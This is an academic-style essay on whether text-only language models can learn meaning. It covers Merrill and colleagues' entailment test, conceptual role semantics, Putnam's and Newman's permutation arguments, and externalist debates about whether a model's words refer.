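Nobody has the exact probabilities, so Merrill and colleagues estimated how large a corpus would have to be for simple counting to work. The difficulty is rare text. If a pair of sentences opens one text in a billion, a corpus of a million texts will probably not contain it at all. They assume that each extra word makes a sentence about 21 times rarer, a figure based on GPT-3's uncertainty about the next word. For sentences of ℓ words, this gives

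n ≈ 128 × 21^(ℓ + 1) / (δε²)

where δ is roughly the acceptable chance of failure and ε is the acceptable error in the logarithm of the score. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, four-word sentences need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, which is about what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences need more than 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much. An error of 1 in the logarithm is also generous, since it lets an estimate be off by a factor of 2.7.

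The calculation appears to contain a slip that makes even these figures far too low. The test requires the probabilities of pairs of sentences. In the appendix, the cost of a pair is correctly given as twice that of one sentence, but the factor of two is later missing from the exponent. Restoring it gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ for four-word sentences and more than 10³² for ten-word ones.

Unlike counting, which is the crudest method, a language model can estimate the probability of a text it has never seen. But the Gricean test still has a weakness, because it requires p(yy), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. Suppose a sentence is repeated this way once in a billion texts, and a model underestimates that probability tenfold. The model's average loss per text rises by only a billionth or two, so training does almost nothing to correct the mistake. *Learning Representations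 through Token Prediction* (2026) describes a similar limit for single words. Accurate prediction guarantees an accurate estimate of the contexts in which a token appears only if the token is frequent enough.

Someone who already knows the cost c of each sentence, perhaps from its length, does not need p(yy). In that case, x entails y when log p(x$) − log p(xy) equals c(y) − c($).

Merrill and colleagues tried the Gricean test on a very small artificial language with three worlds and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of worlds. Simulated Gricean speakers, with α set to 5, produced corpora of between two and ten million texts. Two simple models learned from these corpora. One counted whole texts, and the other, a trigram model, predicted each utterance from the two before it.

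On about 1.1 million pairs of texts, entailed pairs scored closer to zero on average than non-entailed pairs, as the theorem predicts. Longer texts needed more data. The trigram model separated the two groups better and was less sensitive to length, which shows how much a sensible assumption about the structure of text can reduce the data needed. But the simulated speakers were designed to follow the theory, so the simulation couldn't show whether people follow it.

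### The test on real models

The 2024 paper tried the test on natural language, with probabilities from real models. For each pair of sentences, Merrill and colleagues calculated the score

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

which should be about zero if x entails y and higher if it doesn't.

The researchers used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI). The smallest has 2,490 pairs and the largest nearly 393,000. They also used templates to make five smaller sets, each covering one kind of inference. For example, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen".

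The models were the smallest and largest public versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Llama 2, Vicuna and Llama 2's chat version, with 117 million to 70 billion parameters. Vicuna and Llama 2's chat version have post-training, and the rest are text-only models.

The measure of success was the chance that the score ranks a random entailed pair and a random non-entailed pair in the right order, which is 50% for guessing. On all four large collections, the score did clearly better than guessing and better than a baseline that used only the sentences' lengths. But entailed sentences tended to score higher than the others, meaning the models assigned them higher probability as continuations, whereas the theory predicts that they should score lower.

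Models that predicted text better also detected entailment better on the large collections. When Merrill and colleagues followed one model, Pythia-12B, through its training, its performance on three of the collections rose sharply at around a billion tokens.

The result was much the same when Merrill and colleagues left out contradictions, which could have explained the reversal because they count as "non-entailed" and people aren't expected to contradict themselves. The signs were also reversed when they fitted a simple statistical model to find weights for the four log probabilities. The two terms about y alone had smaller weights, perhaps because language models tend to copy text and so overestimate the probability of repetition.

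Results on the template sets were less uniform. The reversed score worked better for passives, quantifiers ("all" and "some") and sentences like "Liam baked Noah a cake". The original score worked better for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers. As the theory describes, adding "I saw James or Olivia" after "I saw James" would be redundant and sound strange because it already follows, while "I saw James and Olivia" adds information.

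Some of the success may have little to do with entailment. An entailed sentence often shares words and a topic with the one before it, and a model may find it likely for that reason alone. A length baseline doesn't rule this out. The passives are better evidence. "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" overlap equally with "Olivia saw Mia", so a model has to respond to who saw whom to prefer the entailed one.

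### Why people repeat themselves

Merrill and colleagues suspected that the theory was wrong about how people write, so they measured how often people write something that already follows from what they have said. They took six consecutive sentences at a time from books, Wikipedia, news, online reviews and question-and-answer pages. They used two trained classifiers to judge whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth, then removed the mistakes by hand.

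The share of sentences that were redundant in this sense ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a Gricean speaker would write such a sentence at most about once in 22,000. Real writers did so roughly 50 to 400 times as often.

About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions. One reviewer complained that a beer had arrived with a lemon in it, then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer's closing remark that the oysters were disappointing. A Wikipedia article rules out the other possible classifications of a fossil animal, then states the one that is left. Real readers need that last sentence, even though a logically perfect reader wouldn't.

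One possible explanation is that people repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. Merrill and colleagues tested this by repeating the first sentence several times before the second, so that readers could not have missed it. If the explanation were right, the test should then have worked in its original direction, but it did not. The reversed test improved, but it also improved when they inserted blank spaces instead, so the gain probably came from giving the model more tokens to compute with.

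Merrill and colleagues prefer an explanation based on arguments and summaries. A good explanation reduces the effort needed to understand its conclusion. If it reduces that effort enough, people will state conclusions that their readers could have worked out, and entailed sentences become more likely. The evidence for this is weak. Adding irrelevant sentences before the conclusion lowered the score in models of about 70 billion parameters, but not consistently in smaller ones. The account doesn't yet predict which kinds of sentence will follow the original test. Merrill and colleagues call it preliminary and say that errors in the models' probabilities might have caused the reversal instead.

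The reversal is less surprising given the paper's simpler theorem about uniformly truthful authors. For these authors, p(yy) equals p(y$), since repeating a sentence and stopping are equally likely. In the example with one or two cats, the entailed pair scores 0 and the reverse pair scores log(4/13), or about −1.2. Entailed pairs therefore score highest, as they did with the real models. Gricean speakers with α below 1 can produce the same pattern. This may be because people avoid contradicting themselves much more reliably than they avoid redundancy.

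The models' probabilities separate entailed pairs from the others to some extent, but Merrill and colleagues needed labelled pairs to discover which group was the entailed one.

The newest models in that study date from 2023. On the large collections, models that predicted text better also detected entailment better, so current models might well do better. Some later theory looks at single words instead of pairs of sentences. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from a table that records only whether each word ever follows each context in the training text. It finds that the main patterns in this table account for the concepts that a trained model's vectors encode.

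A table showing only whether each pair of sentences can appear together could in principle reveal entailment too. If authors never contradicted themselves, sentence x would entail sentence y exactly when nobody could write x together with the negation of y. In a real corpus, though, nearly all pairs of sentences are missing because nobody happened to write them.

### Why the 2021 and 2022 theorems don't conflict

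In the 2021 theorem, even a learner with an assertion oracle fails on some languages. In 2022, Merrill argued that entailment can be recovered from the probabilities of texts alone. The two results are compatible because the learner has different evidence in each.

The 2021 learner gets only finitely many answers, while an ideal language model has the exact probability of each of infinitely many possible texts. For the LEQ programs, those probabilities would show, for every n, whether programmers ever assert that `leq()` equals `True`. If programmers assert only what is true, and sometimes assert each true case, the probabilities determine m.

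Without the exact probabilities, a finite sample of text can make it very plausible that p(xx) equals p(xy), and so that x entails y, but can't prove it. Suppose one author in a trillion has beliefs on which x is true and y is false. Then x doesn't entail y, but for uniformly truthful authors p(xx) exceeds p(xy) by less than a trillionth. A corpus of ten billion texts would almost certainly look the same as one from a language in which x does entail y.

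The two results also concern different tasks. In LEQ, denotations depend on context, but in the 2022 paper a sentence denotes the same set of worlds wherever it occurs. Its languages are therefore strongly transparent, and the 2021 paper also had a positive result for languages of that kind. Neither positive result covers "One is orange", which has no truth conditions until another sentence makes clear what "one" refers to.

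The learners also need different starting knowledge. The 2022 decoder doesn't need assertions, but it needs a correct account of how people choose what to say. Given the reversed results, such an account may be harder to obtain.

### Whether entailment is enough

Merrill and colleagues say that ideal models encode the meanings of sentences in an "inferentialist" sense. Inferentialists hold that the meaning of a sentence is its role in reasoning, that is, what follows from it and what it follows from. On that view, a model that had learned every entailment in English would have learned what English sentences mean. The 2024 paper more carefully makes this conclusion conditional on accepting inferentialism.

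The theorem for truthful authors is awkward for Bender and Koller even if we don't assume inferentialism. They conceded that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from entailment labels. But if authors behave as the theorem assumes, anyone who knows the exact probabilities of unlabelled texts can calculate those labels. Bender and Koller would then have to say either that entailment labels aren't about meaning, or that form can carry some of the same information. The second seems more plausible.

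Entailment is only part of standing meaning. A learner who knows which sentences entail which others may not know which sentence to use when it rains, as in the example of the slab and the rain. Entailment also doesn't show whether any particular sentence is true, since a community that was wrong about everything could still reason perfectly well.

Entailment between sets of worlds is also too coarse for some purposes. "Two plus two is four" and "37 is a prime number" are both true in every possible world, so each entails the other and, by this standard, they mean the same thing. Yet someone could understand one without the other. The problem comes from treating denotations as sets of worlds, so it affects semantic theories of human language as much as claims about models.

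Communicative intent is harder to recover from text than entailment. Cheng and Cotterell contrast their work on what speakers intend with studies of denotation like the 2021 proof. They suggest that when text-only models infer a speaker's intended meaning, it may be because the wording reveals a lot about it. Often the wording reveals little. Someone might write "I have two cats" to turn down a kitten or to warn a guest who has allergies, and the sentence entails "I have a cat" in both cases.

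## The argument that meaning lies in relations among concepts

Inferentialism starts from sentences, but a broader theory treats concepts in much the same way. It holds that the meaning of "stamp", for example, lies largely in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this pattern of relations a *conceptual role*. If the theory is right, a language model might learn much of what "stamp" means without any contact with stamps.

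The cognitive scientists Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use this theory in *Meaning without reference in large language models* to answer Bender and Koller's octopus test. They think the test assumes that reference determines meaning.

### Words without referents

Many meaningful expressions have no referent that anyone could point to. Piantadosi and Hill's examples include "justice", "wit" and "aphid-sized accordion". San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. Expressions can also differ in meaning while referring to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, though people once used both without knowing that they referred to the same object.

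Even a word for an ordinary object can apply to things that nobody had in mind when they learned it. A country could issue glass stamps, or stamps larger than a house for large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. These all seem to count as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them, so a change in the concept of payment also changed the concept of a stamp.

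The examples show that meaning is more than reference. They don't show that a language could have meaning if none of its words referred to anything, since "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense mainly to people who know what aphids and accordions are. They also don't contradict Bender and Koller, whose account of meaning already allowed for things nobody can perceive.

Piantadosi and Hill's more important claim is that if meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, the way to find out whether a model has meanings is to examine those states, not its training objective or data. They think a model can learn the right relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shapes them. They also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was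 given no zinc ions in training, but it often arranges a protein's parts correctly around the place where one belongs.

The claim about data is too strong. A learner can't pick up relations on which its data carry no information, and Bender and Koller's argument is about such relations. Piantadosi and Hill themselves infer from what the octopus has heard, without examining its brain, that it lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like.

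### Which relations count

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) defines a representation's conceptual role as the part it plays in perception, thought and decision-making. The role of "and" is fairly easy to specify. Anyone who understands the word will infer "p and q" from p together with q, and will infer p from "p and q". The roles of "force" and "mass" are harder to specify separately, because students of Newtonian mechanics learn to use the words together to solve problems instead of learning definitions in simpler terms.

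A conceptual role includes only some causes and effects. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on human dining but not any amusement they give to penguins.

Deciding which inferences belong to a word's meaning is much harder. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. If every inference counts, they mean different things by "tiger", and hardly any two people share a meaning. If only inferences that hold by definition count, Block says, "cat" and "dog" have the same meaning. He suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, which would suit a model whose concept of a tiger partly matches a person's. But Piantadosi and Hill's advice to examine a model's internal relations is incomplete until someone says which relations matter. Block calls the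 approach more a framework than a theory.

The philosopher Robert Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, ties concepts to inference in particular. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) imagines a wand that lights up when someone points it at anything "grivey". Cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and microphones aren't. The wand's owner can apply the word without error, yet has no idea what calling a cat grivey means, because nothing follows from it. Similarly, a parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things lacks the concept of red, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they can't be wholly green.

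According to *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, Sellars thought that observation requires the ability to tell stimuli apart reliably and the ability to take part in giving and asking for reasons. The parrot has only the first ability, and a text-only model has at most the second. The model can learn from text that a wholly red ball isn't green, but it has never responded to a red ball.

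A language model may not even reason in Brandom's sense, because he thinks reasoning involves norms. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can ask what entitles them to it. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that current models merely conform to regularities that resemble rules. Block's roles are causal, so a model could have them without anyone holding it responsible for what it writes. Inferentialism therefore gives Piantadosi and Hill less support than it first seems. But Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars, another inferentialist, never clearly explained what the moves in reasoning are, which makes it hard to say exactly what a model fails to do.

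### "Prime number" and "red"

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. It follows that every prime above 2 is odd, and that a prime that divides the product of two whole numbers divides at least one of them. Textbooks state these facts, and a learner who could use them to classify new numbers and prove new results would seem to have the whole concept, since there is nothing further to point at. Some philosophers take a similar view of the numbers themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes the position that "2 + 3 = 5" is about whatever plays the roles of 2, 3 and 5 in any system that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic.

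One can learn a good deal about "red" from text too, such as that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and that red is closer to orange than to blue. But someone who knew only such facts couldn't say which of two cards was red. On Block's account, that ability is part of the role of "red", because roles connect sensory input to behaviour. A text-only model might therefore have the whole role of "prime number" but only part of the role of "red".

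A camera might supply the missing ability, but some philosophers would say something would still be missing. In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt describes how Brian Loar gave conscious experience a foundational role in determining the content of thoughts.

Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, is a difficult case for anyone who thinks a concept's meaning depends on all its usual connections to the senses. Jerry Fodor objected that she could mean what everyone else means by "Water tastes great", although the sight and sound of water played no part in her thinking. This suggests that a concept can survive losing some of those connections, but it doesn't show that the concept could survive losing all of them, since Keller could touch and taste water.

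### One structure, many mappings

The most serious objection is that relations among words don't determine what the words are about. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. According to *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018), Russell held that all our empirical knowledge in physics concerns structure alone.

A theory might claim only that there are three things and a relation that links the first to the second and the second to the third. A rope lying on a slab that lies on a cart would fit. So would Napoleon, a coconut and the number seven, because in logic any list of ordered pairs counts as a relation, including one that pairs Napoleon with the coconut and the coconut with seven. *Is Structure Not Enough* argues that, if Newman is right, Russell's physicists have nothing left to discover except how many things there are.

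The philosopher Hilary Putnam later developed a related argument about words. It begins with sentences that are already true or false and reassigns what their words refer to. Suppose again that the rope is on the slab and the slab is on the cart, and shift every referent by one place:

| Expression | Ordinary referent | Shifted referent |
|---|---|---|
| "the rope" | the rope | the slab |
| "the slab" | the slab | the cart |
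| "the cart" | the cart | the rope |
| "is on" | rope and slab; slab and cart | slab and cart; cart and rope |

"The slab is on the cart" is still true, because it now concerns the cart and the rope, a pair on the new list. "The cart is on the rope" is still false, because it now concerns the rope and the slab, and that pair isn't on the list in that order. Sentences with "not", "and" or "every" also stay true or false as before, since the two changes always cancel out.

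Putnam extended this to possible worlds by choosing a suitable reassignment for each one. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in any world where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. In other worlds the words refer to other things, chosen so that "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same worlds as before. So a learner who knew the truth conditions of every English sentence, and therefore every entailment, still couldn't deduce from them what "cat" refers to.

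### Whether some mappings are better than others

Putnam's argument was about human theories of the world, and it applies to human words as well. Suppose a builder has learned by looking exactly when "The slab is on the cart" is true. The shifted reading fits everything the builder has learned about the sentence. If the argument proves that a model's words aren't about anything, it seems to prove the same about the builder's words, and most people would sooner reject the argument than accept that. But the argument may fail for people and still hold for models. Some philosophers think a word refers to whatever causes its use in the right way, and slabs affect what builders say much more directly than what a language model says.

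David Lewis gave a different answer in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He proposed that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the natural groupings. In the example of the rope, slab and cart, this rules out four of the six ways to assign the names. In those four, "is on" covers one pair in which the first thing is higher and another in which it is lower, so it doesn't match any ordinary relation. The two remaining readings are the usual one and one in which "rope" and "cart" trade places and "is on" means "is directly under".

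More text can rule out the upside-down reading. "If someone takes the cart away, the slab falls" is false as a remark about the rope, unless "falls" also means something else. That new meaning would have to fit everything people write about apples, rain and ladders. Because every extra word must have a natural meaning, fewer mappings are plausible as the vocabulary grows, even though the number of possible mappings doesn't fall. Ten objects allow more than 3.6 million.

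Connecting even one word to the world helps more. If a learner already knows what "is on" means and can see the pile, the two true sentences identify the rope, the slab and the cart at once. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a blog post, similarly rejects as confused the idea that Newman's objection always reduces a theory to a claim about how many things there are. If a theory's observational words keep their usual meanings, the theory also has to fit the observations.

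A text-only model starts without any such words, so Newman's objection applies fully to it. But *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* argues that on one reading of Russell, knowing how things are related without knowing which things they are is "far from trivial". An octopus with that knowledge would know a lot about the islands.

Lewis's proposal doesn't require speakers to know which groupings are natural. If he is right, a model's word "slab" might refer to slabs even if the model couldn't recognise one in a photograph. Bender and Koller's example of unpaired photographs raised the separate question of whether a learner could find the right mapping for itself.

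### Perception, goals and action

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, also think that words get their meaning from a network of concepts, but they argue that the network has to connect to perception, goals and action. They list five things that word meanings should let people do. At a family dinner, for example, people might describe what they see (a dirty knife), respond to what someone says (by fetching a clean one), ask for what they want (a butter knife), combine concepts correctly ("butter" and "knife"), and try to change what others believe (by telling the children that knives go on the right).

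Lake and Murphy warn against treating similarity as meaning. In 1973, psychologists used people's similarity judgements to place mammals on a map, whose two main dimensions seemed to be size and how predatory the animal was. Distances on the map helped to predict how quickly people classified the animals. But knowing that an animal is mid-sized and moderately predatory isn't enough to identify it. Two systems can agree on which things are similar even if one lacks most of the information the other has about them. This weakens some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence, namely the matches between the geometry of a model's vectors and human judgements.

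Lake and Murphy's tests of text-only models are now mainly of historical interest. In its completions, BERT classed "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird, and GPT-2 rated "are rusty" as more likely after "new saws" than after "ancient saws". These mistakes by small, early models don't establish a limit on learning from text.

Lake and Murphy's tests of image systems are more revealing and partly support Piantadosi and Hill. One system recognised ordinary umbrellas perfectly. When they showed it animals sheltering under leaves and flowers, it typically ranked "umbrella" about 181st out of 1,000 labels. It had learned what umbrellas look like but not what they are for. Like Brandom's parrot, it had a connection to the world but lacked much of the conceptual role.

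Goals are harder to get from text. People ask for a butter knife because they want one, while a text-only model learns only which words tend to follow others. Piantadosi and Hill agree that models lack knowledge of the desires behind people's words. They think large models probably do some implicit planning when producing text, but planning a sentence is different from wanting a knife. However, the lack of desires is mostly a problem for communicative intent, since someone who doesn't want a knife can still know what "knife" means.

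Lake and Murphy ask for representations that could support describing and acting if someone attached the right equipment, but they don't require a model to have eyes or hands. Part of the disagreement is therefore testable, because researchers can attach a camera to a text-only model and measure how much it still has to learn.

### Roles and reference together

In 1975 Putnam described a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. People there call it "water" and think about it just as people on Earth think about H₂O. The word "water" therefore has the same conceptual role on both planets but refers to a different substance on each.

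Block imagines that his trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool. He jumps in because he thinks that water puts out fires. His twin on the other planet has the same thought about XYZ and also jumps. The shared part of their thoughts explains why both men jumped, but whether the thoughts are true also depends on what each man's words refer to. Block therefore divides meaning into a narrow part, which is conceptual role inside the head, and a wide part, which covers reference and truth. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same wide meaning but different narrow ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes that philosophers disagree about whether narrow content exists.

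The twins are a counterexample to Piantadosi and Hill's remark that having the right relations among concepts allows someone to determine reference. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that reference is one optional aspect of a word's role, important for "water" but not for every word. Gilbert Harman defended a theory of this sort, in which roles include relations to the objects people see and handle. But then a model whose word "water" refers to nothing lacks part of the word's role, just as it lacks the wide part of the word's meaning on Block's theory. Both theories allow that the model might have the rest.

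Block also holds that narrow meaning, together with the thinker's surroundings, determines reference. His twin's word would have referred to H₂O if the twin had grown up on Earth. A text-only model has no sensory contact with water, so the surroundings that give its words reference, if any do, would have to include the people who wrote its training text.

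## The argument that a model's words inherit their reference

Most English speakers can't tell a beech from an elm, but they can still talk about beeches, because other speakers use the word for beeches and some of them can tell the two apart. Several philosophers think a language model's words could refer to things in much the same way, through the people who wrote its training text.

The argument draws on *externalism* about reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Kripke argued that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone even when nearly all the speaker's beliefs about that person are wrong, whereas many earlier philosophers had held that a name refers to whoever fits those beliefs. Someone names a baby, others learn the name from people who already use it, and centuries later a stranger's use still refers to that baby because the chain began there.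 Putnam described a *division of linguistic labour*, in which ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever tree experts use it for. If someone who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false, which it wouldn't be if the speaker's word covered both kinds of tree.

### What Luke knows about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain externalism with the example of a logic student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is wrong, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. His message is a false claim about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would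 be true.

Now suppose some ants happen to walk in a pattern that spells out the same sentence. Nobody would accuse the ants of a mistake about Peano. Luke's experience of Peano can't explain the difference, because he has none. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. From there, their argument runs:

1. A speaker can refer to Peano without experience of him, substantive true beliefs about him or any ability to tell him from Gödel.
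2. It is enough to belong to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.
3. A model's training text consists of words that such communities used.
4. So if a model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, whatever else it lacks.

Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like Luke than like the ants, since models use language in ordinary ways, but they call this only initial evidence that models belong. They aim to rebut the argument that a model's words can't refer because its only input is strings. The strings have histories, and a word's history can determine what it refers to even if the user knows nothing about that history.

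This argument offers a way to choose among the many mappings between words and things that fit the same text. If B used "blick" for wet weather, an externalist can say that the word refers to wet weather in the octopus's messages too, even though the octopus can't tell which weather that is. Mandelkern and Linzen could be right without Bender and Koller being wrong, because the two papers address different questions. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they are asking whether a model's words have referents, while Bender and Koller asked whether a model could learn how words relate to meanings.

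Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference, drawing on work on contrastive explanation (why one thing is the case rather than another). Suppose two people strike matches and only the dry one lights. Dryness explains the difference, but a dry match doesn't light without being struck. In the same way, history may explain why "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Putnam's other planet. Speakers' intentions can't explain this difference, because they are the same on both planets, but they might still be necessary for the word to refer at all.

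### Intending to speak as others do

Kripke himself held that to continue the chain, a speaker must also intend to use the name for whatever the people they got it from used it for. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but uses it for the aardvark.

Whether models meet this condition depends heavily on how demanding it is. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that speakers must intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. They also deny that speakers must think explicitly about their linguistic community, since small children refer to things without doing so. This leaves only an implicit intention to use a word as others do, which children have.

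Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even this intention. People readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, but a sceptic could hold that intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own, and that models have neither. Mandelkern and Linzen's only firm advice is not to hold models to a higher standard than children.

One sign of such an intention is how a speaker responds to correction. If someone told Luke that Gödel proved the theorem, he would withdraw his claim about Peano rather than insist that by "Peano" he had meant whoever proved it. A text-only model can produce the same response, but if the preceding text is a story about an aardvark called Peano, it will continue the story instead. The model may have no intention of its own, or it may follow whichever use is current in the conversation, as people do. It is hard to see how its behaviour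 alone could show which is true.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, a man who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages directly from his brain. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably still say that Izzy can refer to the mathematician Peano. This is a good reason to think that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but a weaker reason to think that a model can refer, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out.

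Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* also defends reference for AI systems on externalist grounds, but it takes a more radical approach to intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Cappelen and Dever think the standard theories have "crippling anthropocentric biases" and don't apply to AI in their current form. Cappelen and Dever propose to work out what human intentions contribute to reference, and to allow something non-human to contribute the same thing. For example, they imagine a program that rates loan applicants, and ask what would make its output refer to a particular applicant's credit risk.

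This approach does not require finding humanlike intentions in a machine, but it is hard to know how much of the theory one can remove. Kripke's condition excludes the aardvark's owner from the chain, so any replacement has to exclude the same kind of case without letting in every device that repeats a name.

### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposing, internalist tradition. Internalists hold that meaning depends on what goes on in speakers' minds, and that people can communicate because their internal languages overlap enough.

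Baggio and Murphy begin by accepting part of the externalist case and add a reason for it. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, people want to be able to call the sentence false, which they couldn't do if "Peano" referred to nobody. Baggio and Murphy worry that Bender and Koller's view makes the truth of a model's output depend on competing human interpretations.

But they think the externalist argument works for only a few kinds of words, mainly proper names and terms for natural kinds such as "water". The history of "democracy" or "love" doesn't lead back to an object somebody once pointed at. Words like "here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and a model has no obvious location. This restriction is fair. Koch, who also uses a Kripkean theory to argue that models can refer, makes the claim only for names and kind terms. The argument from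 conceptual role is more promising for words like "democracy".

Baggio and Murphy also deny that words on a screen refer at all, citing P. F. Strawson's 1950 view that only people refer. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference lies in what the reader believes produced them. Since Baggio and Murphy hold that models can't form communicative intentions, they conclude that neither the models nor their words can refer.

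An externalist can answer that readers are sometimes wrong about what produced a message. If Luke's friend mistook his text for a software fault, Luke would still have said something false about Peano. So the difference can't lie only in the reader's reaction. It is harder to say whether it lies in Luke's intention or in the history of his words, because his message has both.

Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical importance, however fluent it became. Externalists can agree, because nobody has ever used the trails to refer to anything. The example illustrates externalism at least as well as it challenges it, since externalists would say that only the names produced by a model trained on Wikipedia refer, even if the two models' outputs matched word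 for word.

Another objection is that a model's tokens can be fragments of words. GPT-4's software splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and Baggio and Murphy doubt that such fragments have the right sort of history to inherit reference. But software joins the fragments into whole words before anybody reads them. Similarly, a telegram can be about Peano even though the telegraph breaks his name into dots and dashes that have no history of referring to him.

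Baggio and Murphy are less dismissive in practice than in theory, since they want readers to be able to take "electron" in a model's summary of a physics article as referring to electrons. They suggest counting the characters that a model plays, rather than the model itself, as members of the linguistic community. Readers could then still judge the model's sentences true or false, but on Baggio and Murphy's theory it is unclear how a character without intentions could refer any better than a model without them.

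### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models only pass on what people meant. On this view, a model is more like a library or printing press, which holds or reproduces meaningful text without meaning anything by it, than like a librarian, who can have something new to say.

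Lederman and Mahowald defend this view against the apparent problem that models write sentences no person has written. They argue that even a new sentence can get its meaning from the human text the model was trained on. Unlike Mandelkern and Linzen, they don't think that models belong to speech communities. They argue that a model's words refer because its output depends causally on the intelligibility of its training data. If people had written gibberish, the model would have produced gibberish too.

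Newly coined names are harder to explain this way. Suppose a builder describes three slabs to a model and asks it to name them. The model calls the cracked one "Bertha" and later writes, "Lift Bertha last." The sentence seems to be about that particular slab, but nobody in the training data used "Bertha" for it, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from its training data.

A defender of the library view could reply that the builder gives the name its reference by accepting it. The defender could also reply that "Bertha" is short for "the cracked slab", and that the model inherited the meanings of those words. Kripke allowed that a description can fix what a name refers to. For example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier could introduce "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified it through a telescope.

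The first reply fails if the model, working alone, coins a name for something such as a fault it has found in a program, and uses the name in notes that nobody has read yet. The second reply still applies, but it leaves out the act of naming. Le Verrier had to decide that "Neptune" would stand for the planet that fitted his description, and if the model does something equivalent, it is doing more than passing on other people's reference.

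Lederman and Mahowald point to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist can say that the model intended "Bertha" to name the cracked slab. Intentions in this sense don't require consciousness, and very simple creatures might have them. Someone who rejects interpretationism needs another account of how the name got its reference, or has to deny that the name refers to anything until a person reads it.

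### From words to internal states

A model's words could refer to things even if the model represents nothing. The word "Peano" in a photocopy refers to Peano, but nothing inside the photocopier stands for him. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) therefore ask how a model's vectors, which are lists of numbers, could mean something apart from what people read into them. This extends Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which is the same question about symbols.

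They found researchers using "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the movement of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Asking someone to rephrase a remark |
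| Epistemic | Language and a store of information | A medical program that looks up symptoms in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. A database entry about a disease needs a connection to the disease as much as a word does. A mental image of a football also needs a connection to the football, so they don't accept Harnad's proposal to ground symbols in sensory representations.

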